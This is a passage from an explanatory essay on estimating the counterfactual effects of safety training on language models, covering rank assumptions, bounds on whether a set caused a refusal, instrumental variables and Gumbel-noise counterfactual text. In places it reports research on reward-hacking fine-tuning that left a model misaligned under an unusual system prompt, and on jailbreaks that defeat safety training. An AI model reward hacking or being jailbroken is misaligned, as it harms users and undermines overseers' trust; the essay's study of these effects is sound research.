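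Rank similarity could easily fail for safety training, because developers aim it at the worst failures. If the safety set lowered harm from 40% to 5% in risky runs and from 10% to 8% in calm ones, the risky runs would become safer than the calm ones. A developer who runs an experiment and records the base models can check for this by comparing the ranks of risky runs with and without the set. This check can show that risky runs as a group changed places with calm ones, but not whether two runs from the same base would have done so.

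Han and Xu show that rank similarity is nearly equivalent to a two-way condition on groups of units: if one group's treated outcomes are higher than another's throughout the distribution, its untreated outcomes must be higher too, and vice versa. They propose assuming only one direction. This is reasonable when the ranks under one treatment are a noisier version of the ranks under the other, as might happen if safety training added randomness. The weaker assumption gives bounds on the effect instead of a single number, and an instrument that takes more values can tighten them.

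Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, let the direction vary. They are motivated by robotics, where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how the robot touches it. They instead require that any two models with the same observable data be related by a relabelling of the noise that is the same in every context. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because such a relabelling makes the two models agree on counterfactuals. They show that the requirement is needed with an example much like the one above, in which two models with normal noise produce the same data but one gives the counterfactual y and the other gives −y.

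In simulations where the direction flipped at a threshold, Tan and colleagues' method had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a method that assumed a fixed direction. The shape of the noise may explain part of this success. A model that allows only modest stretching can detect when a skewed distribution flips, because the long tail moves to the other side, but this doesn't work when the noise is symmetric.

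### What repeated training runs show

These methods assume that a run's noise would have been the same under different training. For a language model, part of that noise comes from the base model, which a developer can hold constant. The rest is chance, such as the order of the training examples. A random seed controls much of this chance, but reusing the seed without the safety set does not reproduce the same noise, because the remaining examples fall into different batches.

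In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and study how that distribution depends on the data. In a small regression problem, removing the training example that most affected the distribution as a whole moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A different example had the largest effect on the average prediction. They found a similar pattern in small networks that classify handwritten digits.

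Such a change in spread would contradict the linear counterfactual, which shifts every run's score by the same amount, but it would be consistent with rank invariance. For example, if each run scores U without safety training and 2U − 1 with it, training doubles the spread of the scores and keeps the runs in the same order.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use unrolled differentiation, which comes closer to a counterfactual for a single run. It follows one run step by step, with its random choices fixed, and calculates how the final weights would change if one example counted slightly less in training. It is accurate for small changes, but may not be for one as large as removing an entire safety set.

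How much we can learn about a model's counterfactual from its own score depends on how much of the noise comes from the base model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, give some evidence from small models trained on artificial sequences. They post-trained these models with a reward that treated several answers as equally good, then measured how strongly each model kept its original preferences among those answers. A value of 1 means the preferences did not change.

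In two of the artificial settings, runs from the same pretrained model but with different seeds ended within 0.26 of each other. Across pretrained models, the results ranged from 1.09 to 2.04 in one setting and from 0.66 to 1.38 in the other. In the main setting, all 48 runs from three pretrained models converged on a single answer within each group of equally good ones. All eight seeds led to the same answer in 17 of 18 cases, so the pretrained model usually determined which answer it was. In the remaining case, two of the eight seeds led to the other answer. When the seed can determine which of two distinct outcomes a model reaches, the distribution of a score may have two peaks, and normal noise would describe it poorly.

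Li and colleagues did not study safety training, and they used only three pretrained models per setting. Evidence from other models is mixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites research on BERT, an early language model, in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement between models than changing the pretraining seed. It also cites research in which a model's cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. As its title indicates, identically trained models can fail on different jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), so two such models could have the same overall score and still fail on different requests.

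Results from larger sets of runs also depart from a normal curve. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the share of responses without a final answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41% across three seeds, while the length of the model's reasoning barely changed. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy across those seeds was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, let alone to show whether a distribution is skewed or has two peaks.

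To see how the base model and luck affect the answer, suppose harm rates average 25% without a safety set and 15% with it, and the set lowers the average for every base model by 10 points. The standard deviation is 4 points between base models and 3 points between runs from the same base model, or 5 points in total. A model trained with the set scored 20%, which is 5 points above the average for models trained with it.

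| Assumption | Harm rate without the safety set |
|---|---|
| The model keeps its rank | 30% |
| Its base is the same but its luck is new | 28.2% on average, standard deviation 3.8 points |
| As above, and the base's untrained average is known | that average, standard deviation 3 points |

In the second row, the base accounts for 16/25 of the variance, so the best guess is that it contributed 3.2 of the 5 points and luck contributed the rest. This calculation relies on the normal distribution; if luck had a two-peaked distribution, the split would depend on which peak the model probably came from. In the third row, the developer has retrained the same base many times without the safety set, so they no longer need to guess the base's contribution. More reruns would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't remove the remaining 3 points of uncertainty, which come from the luck of a run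 that never took place.

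## Whether one refusal was caused by safety training

A model often either refuses a request or carries it out. If a model trained with the safety set refuses a harmful request, it might have refused without the set too. Average effects cannot show whether the training caused a particular refusal, but they put bounds on the probability that it did.

### Three probabilities of causation

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, define three quantities for questions of this kind. Applied to refusals, they are:

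- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a model would have carried out the request without the safety set, given that it had the set and refused.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a model would have refused with the set, given that it lacked the set and carried out the request.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that a model would refuse with the set and carry out the request without it.

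PN is the one that answers the question about a refusal someone has already seen.

Suppose the company trains models only from risky bases and decides at random which runs get the safety set. It then sends each finished model a different harmful prompt. Models trained with the set refuse 80% of prompts and models trained without it refuse 60%, as in the invented example. Each prompt is one of four types, and the table shows the two most extreme mixtures of these types that fit the results.

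| How the model would respond | Training makes no response worse | Training makes as many worse as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses with or without the set | 60% | 40% |
| Refuses only with the set | 20% | 40% |
| Refuses only without the set | 0% | 20% |
| Carries out the request either way | 20% | 0% |

Training raises the refusal rate by 20 points, so the second row must exceed the third by 20 points. The third row is at most 20%, because models with the set carry out only 20% of prompts. The second row, PNS, is therefore between 20% and 40%. Since models with the set refuse 80% of prompts, PN is between 20/80 and 40/80, or 25% and 50%. By the same reasoning, PS is between 50% and 100%.

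Write p₁ for the refusal rate with the set and p₀ for the rate without it. The general bounds are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

and dividing all three parts by p₁ gives the bounds on PN. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions, however large the experiment.

If safety training never makes any output less safe, an assumption called monotone response, the third row is zero. PNS and PN then equal the lower ends of their ranges, 20% and 25%. This value of PN is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, which epidemiologists also calculate and often call the fraction of cases attributable to an exposure. Tian and Pearl object to that name because the number is only a lower bound on PN unless monotone response holds, and people who use it rarely state that assumption.

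Courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubles the risk. An increase that large guarantees that PN is above 50%. Refusals would rarely pass this test. If models trained without the set refuse 60% of requests, the lower bound on PN cannot exceed 40%, even if models trained with it refuse everything.

### When engineers choose which runs to train

In the company's ordinary records, the engineers used the safety set more often on risky bases. Suppose each of the 1,000 runs in those records received one prompt. On average, 44.25% of the runs would use the set and refuse, 39% would lack the set and refuse, and 8.5% would lack it and carry out the request. The refusal rate would be 84.3% with the set and 82.1% without it. The usual formula for the attributable fraction gives 2.6%, so an analyst might conclude that the set caused almost none of the refusals.

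The records alone put no limits on PN, but the records and an experiment together do. Suppose an experiment on the same mix of bases shows that 75% of runs would refuse if none used the set. In the records, 83.25% refused, so using the set on some runs raised the refusal rate by 8.25 points. All of that increase is among trained runs, and trained runs that refused make up 44.25% of all runs, so PN is at least 8.25/44.25, or 18.6%.

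The experiment also gives an upper limit on PN. Without the set, 25% of all runs would carry out the request. Untrained runs account for 8.5 points of this, which leaves 16.5 points among trained runs. Training can't have caused more refusals than that, so PN is at most 16.5/44.25, or 37.3%. The lower limit is seven times the figure from the records alone.

### Bounds with an instrument

Without an experiment, the company still has the scheduling flag, which changes how often runs use the set. The expected results with one prompt per run are as follows.

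| | Flag off | Flag on |
|---|---|---|
| Used the set and carried out the request | 6.25% | 10.25% |
| Used the set and refused | 28.75% | 59.75% |
| Lacked the set and carried out the request | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Lacked the set and refused | 52.5% | 25.5% |

The estimated effect on harmful responses among compliers is −11.4 points, but the average effect over all runs could be anywhere from −37 to +28 points. Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026), in *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables*, explain such intervals as a missing-data problem. If there are no defiers, the average effect is a weighted sum of the effects for always-takers, compliers and never-takers. Calculating it requires six harm rates, and two of them can't be determined from the data.

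When the flag is off, only always-takers use the set, so their harm rate with it is 6.25/35, or 17.9%. When the flag is on, only never-takers lack the set, so their harm rate without it is 4.5/30, or 15%. Subtracting these two groups leaves the compliers. The last two columns below give each group's smallest and largest possible contribution to the average effect, in percentage points.

| Group | Share of runs | Harm rate with the set | Harm rate without it | Lowest | Highest |
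|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 35% | 17.9% | unknown | −28.75 | +6.25 |
| Compliers | 35% | 11.4% | 22.9% | −4 | −4 |
| Never-takers | 30% | unknown | 15% | −4.5 | +25.5 |
| All runs | 100% | | | −37.25 | +27.75 |

At the lowest total, every always-taker would have carried out the request without the set, and no never-taker would have carried it out with the set. At the highest total, the reverse is true. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data don't rule out either one.

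The same limits follow from the first table: 0.1025 + 0.525 − 1 = −0.3725 and 1 − 0.125 − 0.5975 = 0.2775. Both calculations use formulas that Balke and Pearl derived in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013, first published in 1994) for a yes-or-no instrument, treatment and outcome. They sorted units into 16 types, one for each combination of four possible responses to the instrument and four possible responses to the treatment. The data fix certain sums of the types' shares, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest average effects that those sums allow. In general, each limit has eight formulas. The lower limit is the largest of its eight values, and the upper limit is the smallest of its eight.

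Balke and Pearl did not assume that there are no defiers, and their bounds for the flag data are the same as those in the table. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables (2023)* notes that assuming no defiers simplifies the formulas but does not narrow the bounds. With a randomised instrument and no defiers, recording more about each run, such as the base model's size, does not narrow them either, so the width would still be 65 points.

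Locher and colleagues suggest working out which values of the unknown rates would change a decision. If the set has no average effect on always-takers, it still reduces harm on average over all runs unless it raises the never-takers' harm rate from 15% to more than 28%. An engineer may be able to judge whether such an increase is believable. It would be surprising if the never-takers are mostly calm bases that the engineers saw no need to train.

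An instrument can reveal little about people whose treatment it does not change. In a real trial of 40,373 women with very dense breast tissue, researchers offered some of them extra MRI screening, and 41% of those invited did not have it. Screening lowered breast cancer incidence among compliers by 0.42 percentage points. For all the women, the bounds on the effect ran from a reduction of 0.45 points to an increase of 40.2 points, because no one observed what screening would have done for the women who declined it.

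Under the monotone response assumption, always-takers would have done no better without the safety set and never-takers would do no worse with it, so each group contributes at most zero to the average effect. The average effect then lies between −37.25 and −4 points. The assumption implies that this effect is negative, but it does not raise the lower limit.

The flag data also limit PN for a single refusal. Among flagged runs, 59.75% used the set and refused. Always-takers account for 28.75 of these percentage points and compliers for the other 31. By the same reasoning as in the randomised experiment, the set caused between 4 and 8 points of the compliers' refusals. It could have caused none or all of the always-takers' refusals. PN for a flagged run that used the set and refused is therefore between 4/59.75 and 36.75/59.75, or about 7% to 62%. Monotone response lowers the upper limit only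 to 55%, because it doesn't limit how many of the always-takers' refusals the set caused. The no-defiers condition matters here, since the range without it is 0% to 69%.

Some data give much tighter limits on an individual case. Balke and Pearl invented a lawsuit over an antacid called PeptAid, after a marketing firm had mailed free samples to random households. By their bounds, taking the drug lowered the risk of an ulcer by between 15 and 23 points on average. But for people like the plaintiff, who received a sample, took the drug and got an ulcer, there was at least a 93% chance that they would not have had the ulcer without it. A safety set could likewise reduce harm on average and still almost certainly have caused a particular harmful answer. The PeptAid data are unusual, though, because only 31% of people who received a sample took the drug, compared with 64% of the rest. The example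 therefore depends on a large number of defiers.

### The instrumental inequality

These bounds are meaningful only if the instrument is valid. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 1995) shows that data can sometimes prove an instrument invalid, even if the no-defiers condition fails.

Consider runs that would carry out the request if they had the safety set. By exclusion, the flag cannot change this. A run therefore cannot belong both to the group that would use the set and carry out the request with the flag off, and to the group that would use the set and refuse with the flag on. The two groups do not overlap, so their shares add up to at most 100%:

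P(used the set, carried out | flag off) + P(used the set, refused | flag on) ≤ 1

Swapping the two outcomes and considering runs without the set give three similar inequalities. All four together are the instrumental inequality for yes-or-no variables. In the flag data the four sums are 66%, 39%, 57% and 38%, so the flag easily satisfies all four. The largest sum in the PeptAid data is 99%, so close to the limit that few mixtures of types are possible, which is why Balke and Pearl's limits for the plaintiff were so tight.

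A violation means that the outcome changes too much with the instrument while the treatment stays the same. If the company set the flag at random, a violation would show that the flag affects behaviour by some route other than the safety set. If the company could instead rule out any such route, a violation would show that the flag was related to the confounders.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an instrument is valid. Even if the flag by itself prevented every harmful response, the largest of the four sums would be only 76%. The stricter checks that assume no defiers would detect that case, because no run that was both flagged and trained would then carry out the request. But they would not detect a direct effect that lowered harm in flagged runs by up to 5.7 points on average. A direct effect of 5.7 points would move the Wald ratio from −11.4 to about −28.

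With yes-or-no variables, passing this check means that some valid instrument could have produced the same data. According to *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs (2012)*, passing does not guarantee this when the instrument has three values, and there is nothing to test when the treatment is continuous. A company that measured safety training by the amount of data, on a continuous scale, therefore could not use this check.

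### Estimating bounds from limited data

With only a few hundred runs, the company would have to estimate the proportions in the first flag table, and the limits would carry sampling error. The calculation gets harder when the analyst also wants to use many recorded traits of each run. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2026), in *IV-ICL*, train a neural network to estimate the limits directly:

1. Generate an artificial dataset with a valid instrument. For each unit, draw the probabilities of Balke and Pearl's 16 types, which determine the true average effect.
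2. Give the network the dataset without the types and train it to predict the true effect as a probability distribution.
3. Repeat this for about 67 million datasets.
4. Give the trained network a real dataset and take the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of its prediction as the limits.

Datasets that look alike can have different true effects, so the network learns to spread its prediction over all the effects that fit. The training objective heavily penalises giving a low probability to an effect that turns out to be true. Some older Bayesian methods use an objective that penalises this error only lightly, and they can settle on one narrow range. In ten artificial datasets where the limits of the possible effects were known, IV-ICL's interval always contained the full range, while the interval from one of the older Bayesian methods never did.

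The method's narrowest intervals are harder to trust. Balazadeh and colleagues also added an artificial instrument and artificial confounding to data from a real experiment on class sizes. With a weak instrument, IV-ICL's interval was 0.23 wide, on a scale where 1 is the width without an instrument. Four methods that used Balke and Pearl's formulas gave widths between 0.66 and 0.82. Those formulas give the tightest limits possible without further assumptions, so a much narrower interval probably reflects the artificial datasets used to train the network. All the intervals contained the experiment's own estimate, but they may have missed other effects consistent with the data. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee valid intervals when real data differ from the training datasets.

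If the company has recorded one flag and no other traits, it can do the calculation by hand. A tool like IV-ICL might help if the company also had dozens of measurements of each base model.

### Whether safety training makes some responses worse

Monotone response strongly affects these answers, and its plausibility depends first on what counts as a worse response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions (2025)* describes training that rewards safe answers instead of outright refusals. A model trained this way may give safety advice or a harmless partial answer to a request it would otherwise have refused. Monotone response would then fail by design if the outcome is refusal, but it could still hold if the outcome is harm. An analyst could also record whether each response is a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation (2026)* proves tight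 bounds for outcomes and treatments with any finite number of values.

No published study appears to have counted the prompts on which safety training made a model more harmful. An experiment can still refute monotone response if it shows that training lowers the refusal rate for some kind of prompt. Suppose half of the company's prompts are in English and half in Japanese, and training changes the refusal rates as follows.

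| | Without the set | With the set | Prompts refused only with the set | Prompts refused only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 95% | 45% to 50% | 0% to 5% |
| Japanese | 70% | 65% | 0% to 30% | 5% to 35% |
| All prompts | 60% | 80% | 22.5% to 40% | 2.5% to 20% |

The overall rates are the same as before, but splitting the prompts disproves monotone response, because training must have made the response worse on at least 2.5% of them. The split also makes the estimate slightly more precise by raising the lower limit on PN from 25% to 28%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams (2026)* shows more generally that partial knowledge of what causes what can tighten such bounds.

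The choice of languages has some basis in research. *Alignment Backfire (2026)* found that more alignment reduced harmful group behaviour among simulated language-model agents in English but increased it in Japanese. The study measured group behaviour and did not compare one model before and after safety training, so it only suggests where a developer might look for reversals.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that apparently good data can make some responses worse. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on examples of reward hacking that came with an unusual system prompt (a standing instruction to the model). After training, 6.7% of the model's responses under that prompt were misaligned. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with ordinary helpful answers under a normal system prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under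 the normal prompt, misalignment stayed close to the original model's level.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with the unusual prompt. Their clean data were not safety data and the models were small, but the result undermines the simplest argument for monotone response, that adding good examples can only help. A test that used only normal prompts would have missed the increase.

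A developer who keeps the base model can test monotone response directly by training copies of it with and without the safety set, sending both the same prompts, and looking for prompts that the copy with the set refuses less often. This requires more than one answer per prompt from each copy. If both copies refuse a prompt half the time, then in a quarter of single-answer comparisons the copy with the set will answer while the other refuses, even though the safety set has changed nothing.

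Using the same base matters a great deal because pretraining also affects which prompts a model refuses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gave 150 small models the same safety training and collected 20 responses from each to more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts. The rates at which models failed to refuse each prompt had a correlation of 0.98 for models from the same pretraining run, but 0.81 for models from separate runs on the same data. Comparing different base models would therefore show lower refusal rates on many prompts for reasons unrelated to the safety set. With the same base, randomness in the later training should add few false reversals, at least for models of this size.

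To avoid being misled by lucky samples, the study's researchers also used half of a model's responses to pick the prompts it failed on most often, then measured the failure rate on the other half. A developer looking for reversals could do the same, since some of the prompts that seem worst in the first half will look normal in the second. The developer would also need to discard incoherent responses before counting. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability (2026)* gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers made too little sense to be reliably judged "safe" or "unsafe".

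## How one written answer would have differed

Suppose a developer has two checkpoints, one trained with the safety set and one without it. The first has answered a harmful request, and the developer wants to know what the second would have written instead. Running the second on the same request is not enough, because a language model's word choices are partly random, and some of the difference between the two answers would be due to chance.

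### How a model draws a token

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token v) = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

A sampler draws one token with these probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the sampler draws a token that ends the answer.

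The probabilities do not determine how the sampler uses its random numbers. One way to do it is the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the sampler draws a noise value g = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. Such values follow what is called a Gumbel distribution. The sampler then picks

the token v with the largest total, score of v + g of v.

This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Since all the randomness is in the noise, the same scores and the same noise always give the same token. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, works this way.

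### Inferring the noise and swapping the model

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use the trick to generate a counterfactual text in three steps:

1. Infer noise that would have led the first model to write the observed answer.
2. Replace the first model with the second.
3. Generate an answer from the second model with the same noise.

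For example, suppose an answer can begin with only three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well". The checkpoint trained with the safety set gives them probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the other checkpoint gives them 30%, 50% and 20%. The checkpoint trained with the safety set has written "Sorry". The logarithms of the probabilities can serve as scores, and one possible set of noise values is as follows.

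| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the safety set | −0.51 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Inferred noise | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Total with the safety set | **−0.11** | −0.71 | −1.91 |
| Score without the safety set | −1.20 | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| Total without the safety set | −0.80 | **0.21** | −1.91 |

With this noise, the second checkpoint would have begun with "Sure". But we know from the observed token only that "Sorry" had the largest total, and many other noise values would have had the same result. The method therefore draws the noise at random from the values that fit. It first draws the winning total, here −0.11, from a Gumbel distribution. It then draws a total for each other token, none larger than the winning total, and subtracts the scores from the totals to get the noise. Another draw might give noise values of 1.50, 0.20 and 0.10, and then both checkpoints would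 write "Sorry".

Over all the noise draws that would have made the trained checkpoint write "Sorry", the second checkpoint would have begun with "Sorry" 50% of the time, "Sure" 42% and "Well" 8%. With fresh noise, the figures would be 30%, 50% and 20%, so knowing that the trained checkpoint wrote "Sorry" raises the chance that the second would have too. The first set of figures follows from a formula in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) for the chance that two distributions give the same outcome when they share Gumbel noise.

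For a whole answer, the method repeats this at every position, and the second checkpoint continues its own text so far rather than the original answer. If the new answer is longer than the original, the method draws new noise for the extra tokens.

A developer who saved the random seed can skip the first step and run the second checkpoint on the same prompt with the same seed, which gives one answer instead of a range of possible ones. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at every token for a similar purpose. A single seed would not be enough for them because they keep the model fixed and change a word in its output, which can shift later tokens to new positions in the random sequence.

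### Side effects of changing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to check whether common ways of changing a model affect more than they are meant to. They tested three kinds of change on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B:

- Knowledge editing, which changes a few weights to alter one fact. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- Steering, which shifts the model's internal activations as it writes. One version aimed at honesty and another at the gender of the person described.
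- Instruction tuning, for which they compared Llama 3 with its released instruction-tuned version. This is the closest of the three to safety fine-tuning.

For each change, they gave the original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let it write up to 25 more tokens, and generated the counterfactual continuation. Few of these sentences were related to the intended change, so a precise change should have left most of them unchanged. They measured edit distance, the share of the text that would have to change to turn one continuation into the other. Knowledge editing was the most precise, with an edit distance of 10% to 15%. Instruction tuning often changed the facts. For example, the original continuation described a man as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while the counterfactual described him as a politician. He was in reality an academic.

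Edit distance exaggerates some of these effects, because a small change in probabilities can change one token, and every later token then follows a different text. Chatzi and colleagues saw this in a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct. They changed only the name of a ship's captain, from Lyra to Maeve, in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The second sentence matched the original word for word, but the third began to differ, and the story ended happily instead of sadly. Across 4,000 altered outputs from two models, reusing the noise still kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

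Ravfogel and colleagues also examined 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Fresh samples from the edited model would probably mention Rome more often than these counterfactuals do, because the counterfactuals reuse noise from sentences in which the original model chose "Paris", and that noise favours "Paris". Some counterfactuals also changed unrelated details. In one, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

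### Counterfactual stability

The assumptions that identified counterfactual safety scores do not carry over to tokens. Rank invariance requires ordered outcomes, and any ordering of tokens such as "Sorry" and "Sure" would be arbitrary. The noise also has a separate value for each token in the vocabulary, so an analyst cannot recover them from one observed token as they could recover a single noise value from a continuous score.

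Normal noise also cannot replace Gumbel noise without changing the text the model writes. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a theorem about rules that add independent noise from one common distribution to each option's score and pick the option with the largest total. With more than two options, such a rule reproduces the softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel.

The condition that replaces rank invariance is counterfactual stability, from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Let p be the probabilities under the first model and q those under the second, and suppose the first model produced token i. Then the counterfactual token cannot be j if

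q(i)/p(i) ≥ q(j)/p(j).

In words, the outcome can switch from i to j only if j has become more likely relative to i. In the example, removing the safety set multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by 0.5, "Sure" by 2.5 and "Well" by 1. "Sorry" can therefore change to "Well" or "Sure", and "Well" can change to "Sure", but "Sure" cannot change. Oberst and Sontag prove that the Gumbel-max rule always satisfies this condition.

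With only two outcomes, stability implies a form of monotone response. If training raises the chance of refusal on a prompt, no value of the noise makes the model refuse before training and give a harmful answer after it. This was a claim about the effect of training in the discussion of single refusals, but here it can follow from the design of the sampler.

With three or more outcomes, stability can allow a treatment that looks harmless overall to make some individual outcomes worse. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, give a medical example in which the outcomes "bad", "better" and "best" have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% without treatment and 20%, 20% and 60% with it. Stability allows a patient whose outcome was "better" without treatment to have a "bad" one with it, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not of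 "bad". Under Gumbel noise, this would happen to about 6% of those patients. If the outcomes were a harmful answer, a partly safe one and a refusal, safety training could likewise turn some partly safe answers into harmful ones.

Stability can also fail in practice because many samplers choose only from a shortlist of the most likely tokens. Chatzi and colleagues note that this removes the guarantee. The observed token can become more likely relative to another token yet be replaced by it, if a third token has pushed the observed one off the shortlist. In their tests, reusing the noise still kept texts similar.

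### Other ways to share the noise

A different sampler can have the same output probabilities but give different counterfactuals. One classical method lists the tokens in a fixed order, assigns each a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 with length equal to its probability, and draws one random number from that interval. It outputs the token whose segment contains the number. The table shows what the checkpoint without the safety set would have written, given that the other checkpoint wrote "Sorry".

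| How the two checkpoints share noise | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| One number, in the order "Sorry", "Sure", "Well" | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One number, in the order "Sorry", "Well", "Sure" | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| As in the second row, but the second checkpoint uses 1 minus the number | 0% | 67% | 33% |

No amount of text from the two checkpoints could distinguish between these rows, because each checkpoint's token frequencies are the same in all four. The last row, which resembles the order-reversing explanation of safety scores, violates stability. The first three satisfy it, so stability does not determine the answer. It does fix the first column, because "Sorry" became less likely relative to both other tokens, and under stability neither of them could have turned into it. But stability allows the chance of "Sure" to be anything from 17%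 to 50%, compared with 17% to 83% without stability.

Listing tokens in order does not always satisfy stability. In an example from Oberst and Sontag with four outcomes, the second outcome's probability stays at 25% while the third's falls from 30% to 25%. Under one ordering, the second outcome still becomes the third. If the last two outcomes in the list are swapped, the second becomes the fourth instead.

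Haugh and Singal argue that analysts should justify any use of stability with domain knowledge and report bounds over all the mechanisms they consider possible. Ravfogel and colleagues agree that other mechanisms exist, but defend theirs because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice. Lorberbom and colleagues choose the mechanism that makes an estimate least noisy. They also show that Gumbel noise does not make two models agree as often as possible. In the example, the checkpoints write the same first token 65% of the time with Gumbel noise, although 70% is achievable. No single mechanism achieves the maximum for every pair of distributions.

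A developer has an advantage over a doctor here, because anyone with the code can read the developer's sampler. If it uses Gumbel noise, the first row describes what would have happened if someone had loaded the other weights and kept the same random numbers. The probabilities are also known exactly. Oberst and Sontag had to estimate theirs from 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, and their estimated model did not include blood sugar. It wrongly predicted that many patients who died would have lived under a new treatment policy. If a company keeps its sampler secret, though, the choice of row for its model's answer is an assumption.

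*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) lets users adjust how closely a counterfactual resembles the original. It infers noise from essays and summaries written by students rather than by a model, and uses that noise to generate improved versions that stay close to the student's own. It multiplies the noise by a number β, and a larger β makes the result more similar. In a test on student summaries, the agreement between the intended score and a grading model's score was 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.33 for the best rival method. This is useful for teaching, but it is a valid account of what a model would have written only when β is 1, because any other value changes the model's own probabilities.

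### Counterfactuals about meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that shared noise preserves tokens rather than meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, the inferred noise would still favour the token "2", but option 2 in the lion scene is to face the animal, so the method makes a cautious agent look reckless.

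Their alternative first sorts actions into categories, such as cautious and courageous. It infers noise for the observed category instead of the tokens, and uses that noise to work out how likely each category is in the new situation. It then draws an action that fits. Within a category, the chance of each action is

P(action | category) = P(category | action) × P(action) / P(category)

where all the probabilities on the right are those of the model in the new situation. A trained classifier or another language model can do the sorting. The method needs only samples from the model, not its scores, although it needs many of them.

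Pona and colleagues compared this category method with the shared token noise of Ravfogel and colleagues on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, steering the model from male to female subjects. With professions as the categories, the most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with the category method and 40% with token noise. In one case, token noise turned a journalist into an attorney, while the category method kept the journalist. In a second test, they changed the last token of a Reddit comment and tracked the emotion in the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases with the category method and 32% with token noise. For a small Llama model, the rates were 5% and 37%. The gaps were smaller when another language model chose the categories (41% compared with 67% for Llama).

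These results show that the method preserves the chosen category, as it was designed to, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. If steering a model towards women really makes it write about different professions, a method that keeps the profession fixed hides an effect the developer would want to know about. The bear example is more convincing because the meaning of the token itself had changed.

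For safety training, the natural categories are refusing and complying. Suppose the checkpoint with the safety set refuses a certain prompt 80% of the time and the one without it refuses 60% of the time. If the first has refused and the noise for the category satisfies stability, the second would also have refused with probability 60/80, or 75%. The developer would show a typical refusal from the second checkpoint three times out of four and a typical harmful answer otherwise. With shared token noise, the chance of a harmful answer could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, which is also the range for the probability of necessity at these rates. Which method to use depends on whether the developer is asking about this exact text or about the decision to refuse.

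### Sampling noise and training noise

The swap needs no instrument when both checkpoints are available. The experimenter chooses which weights to load and which noise to use, so nothing that influenced the choice of training data can confound the comparison. Corvelo Benz and colleagues therefore attribute any remaining difference between two models' outputs to their architecture and weights.

Sharing noise also makes average comparisons cheaper. If the scores of two models are positively correlated under shared noise, then

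variance of the difference with shared noise = variance with separate noise − 2 × covariance of the two scores.

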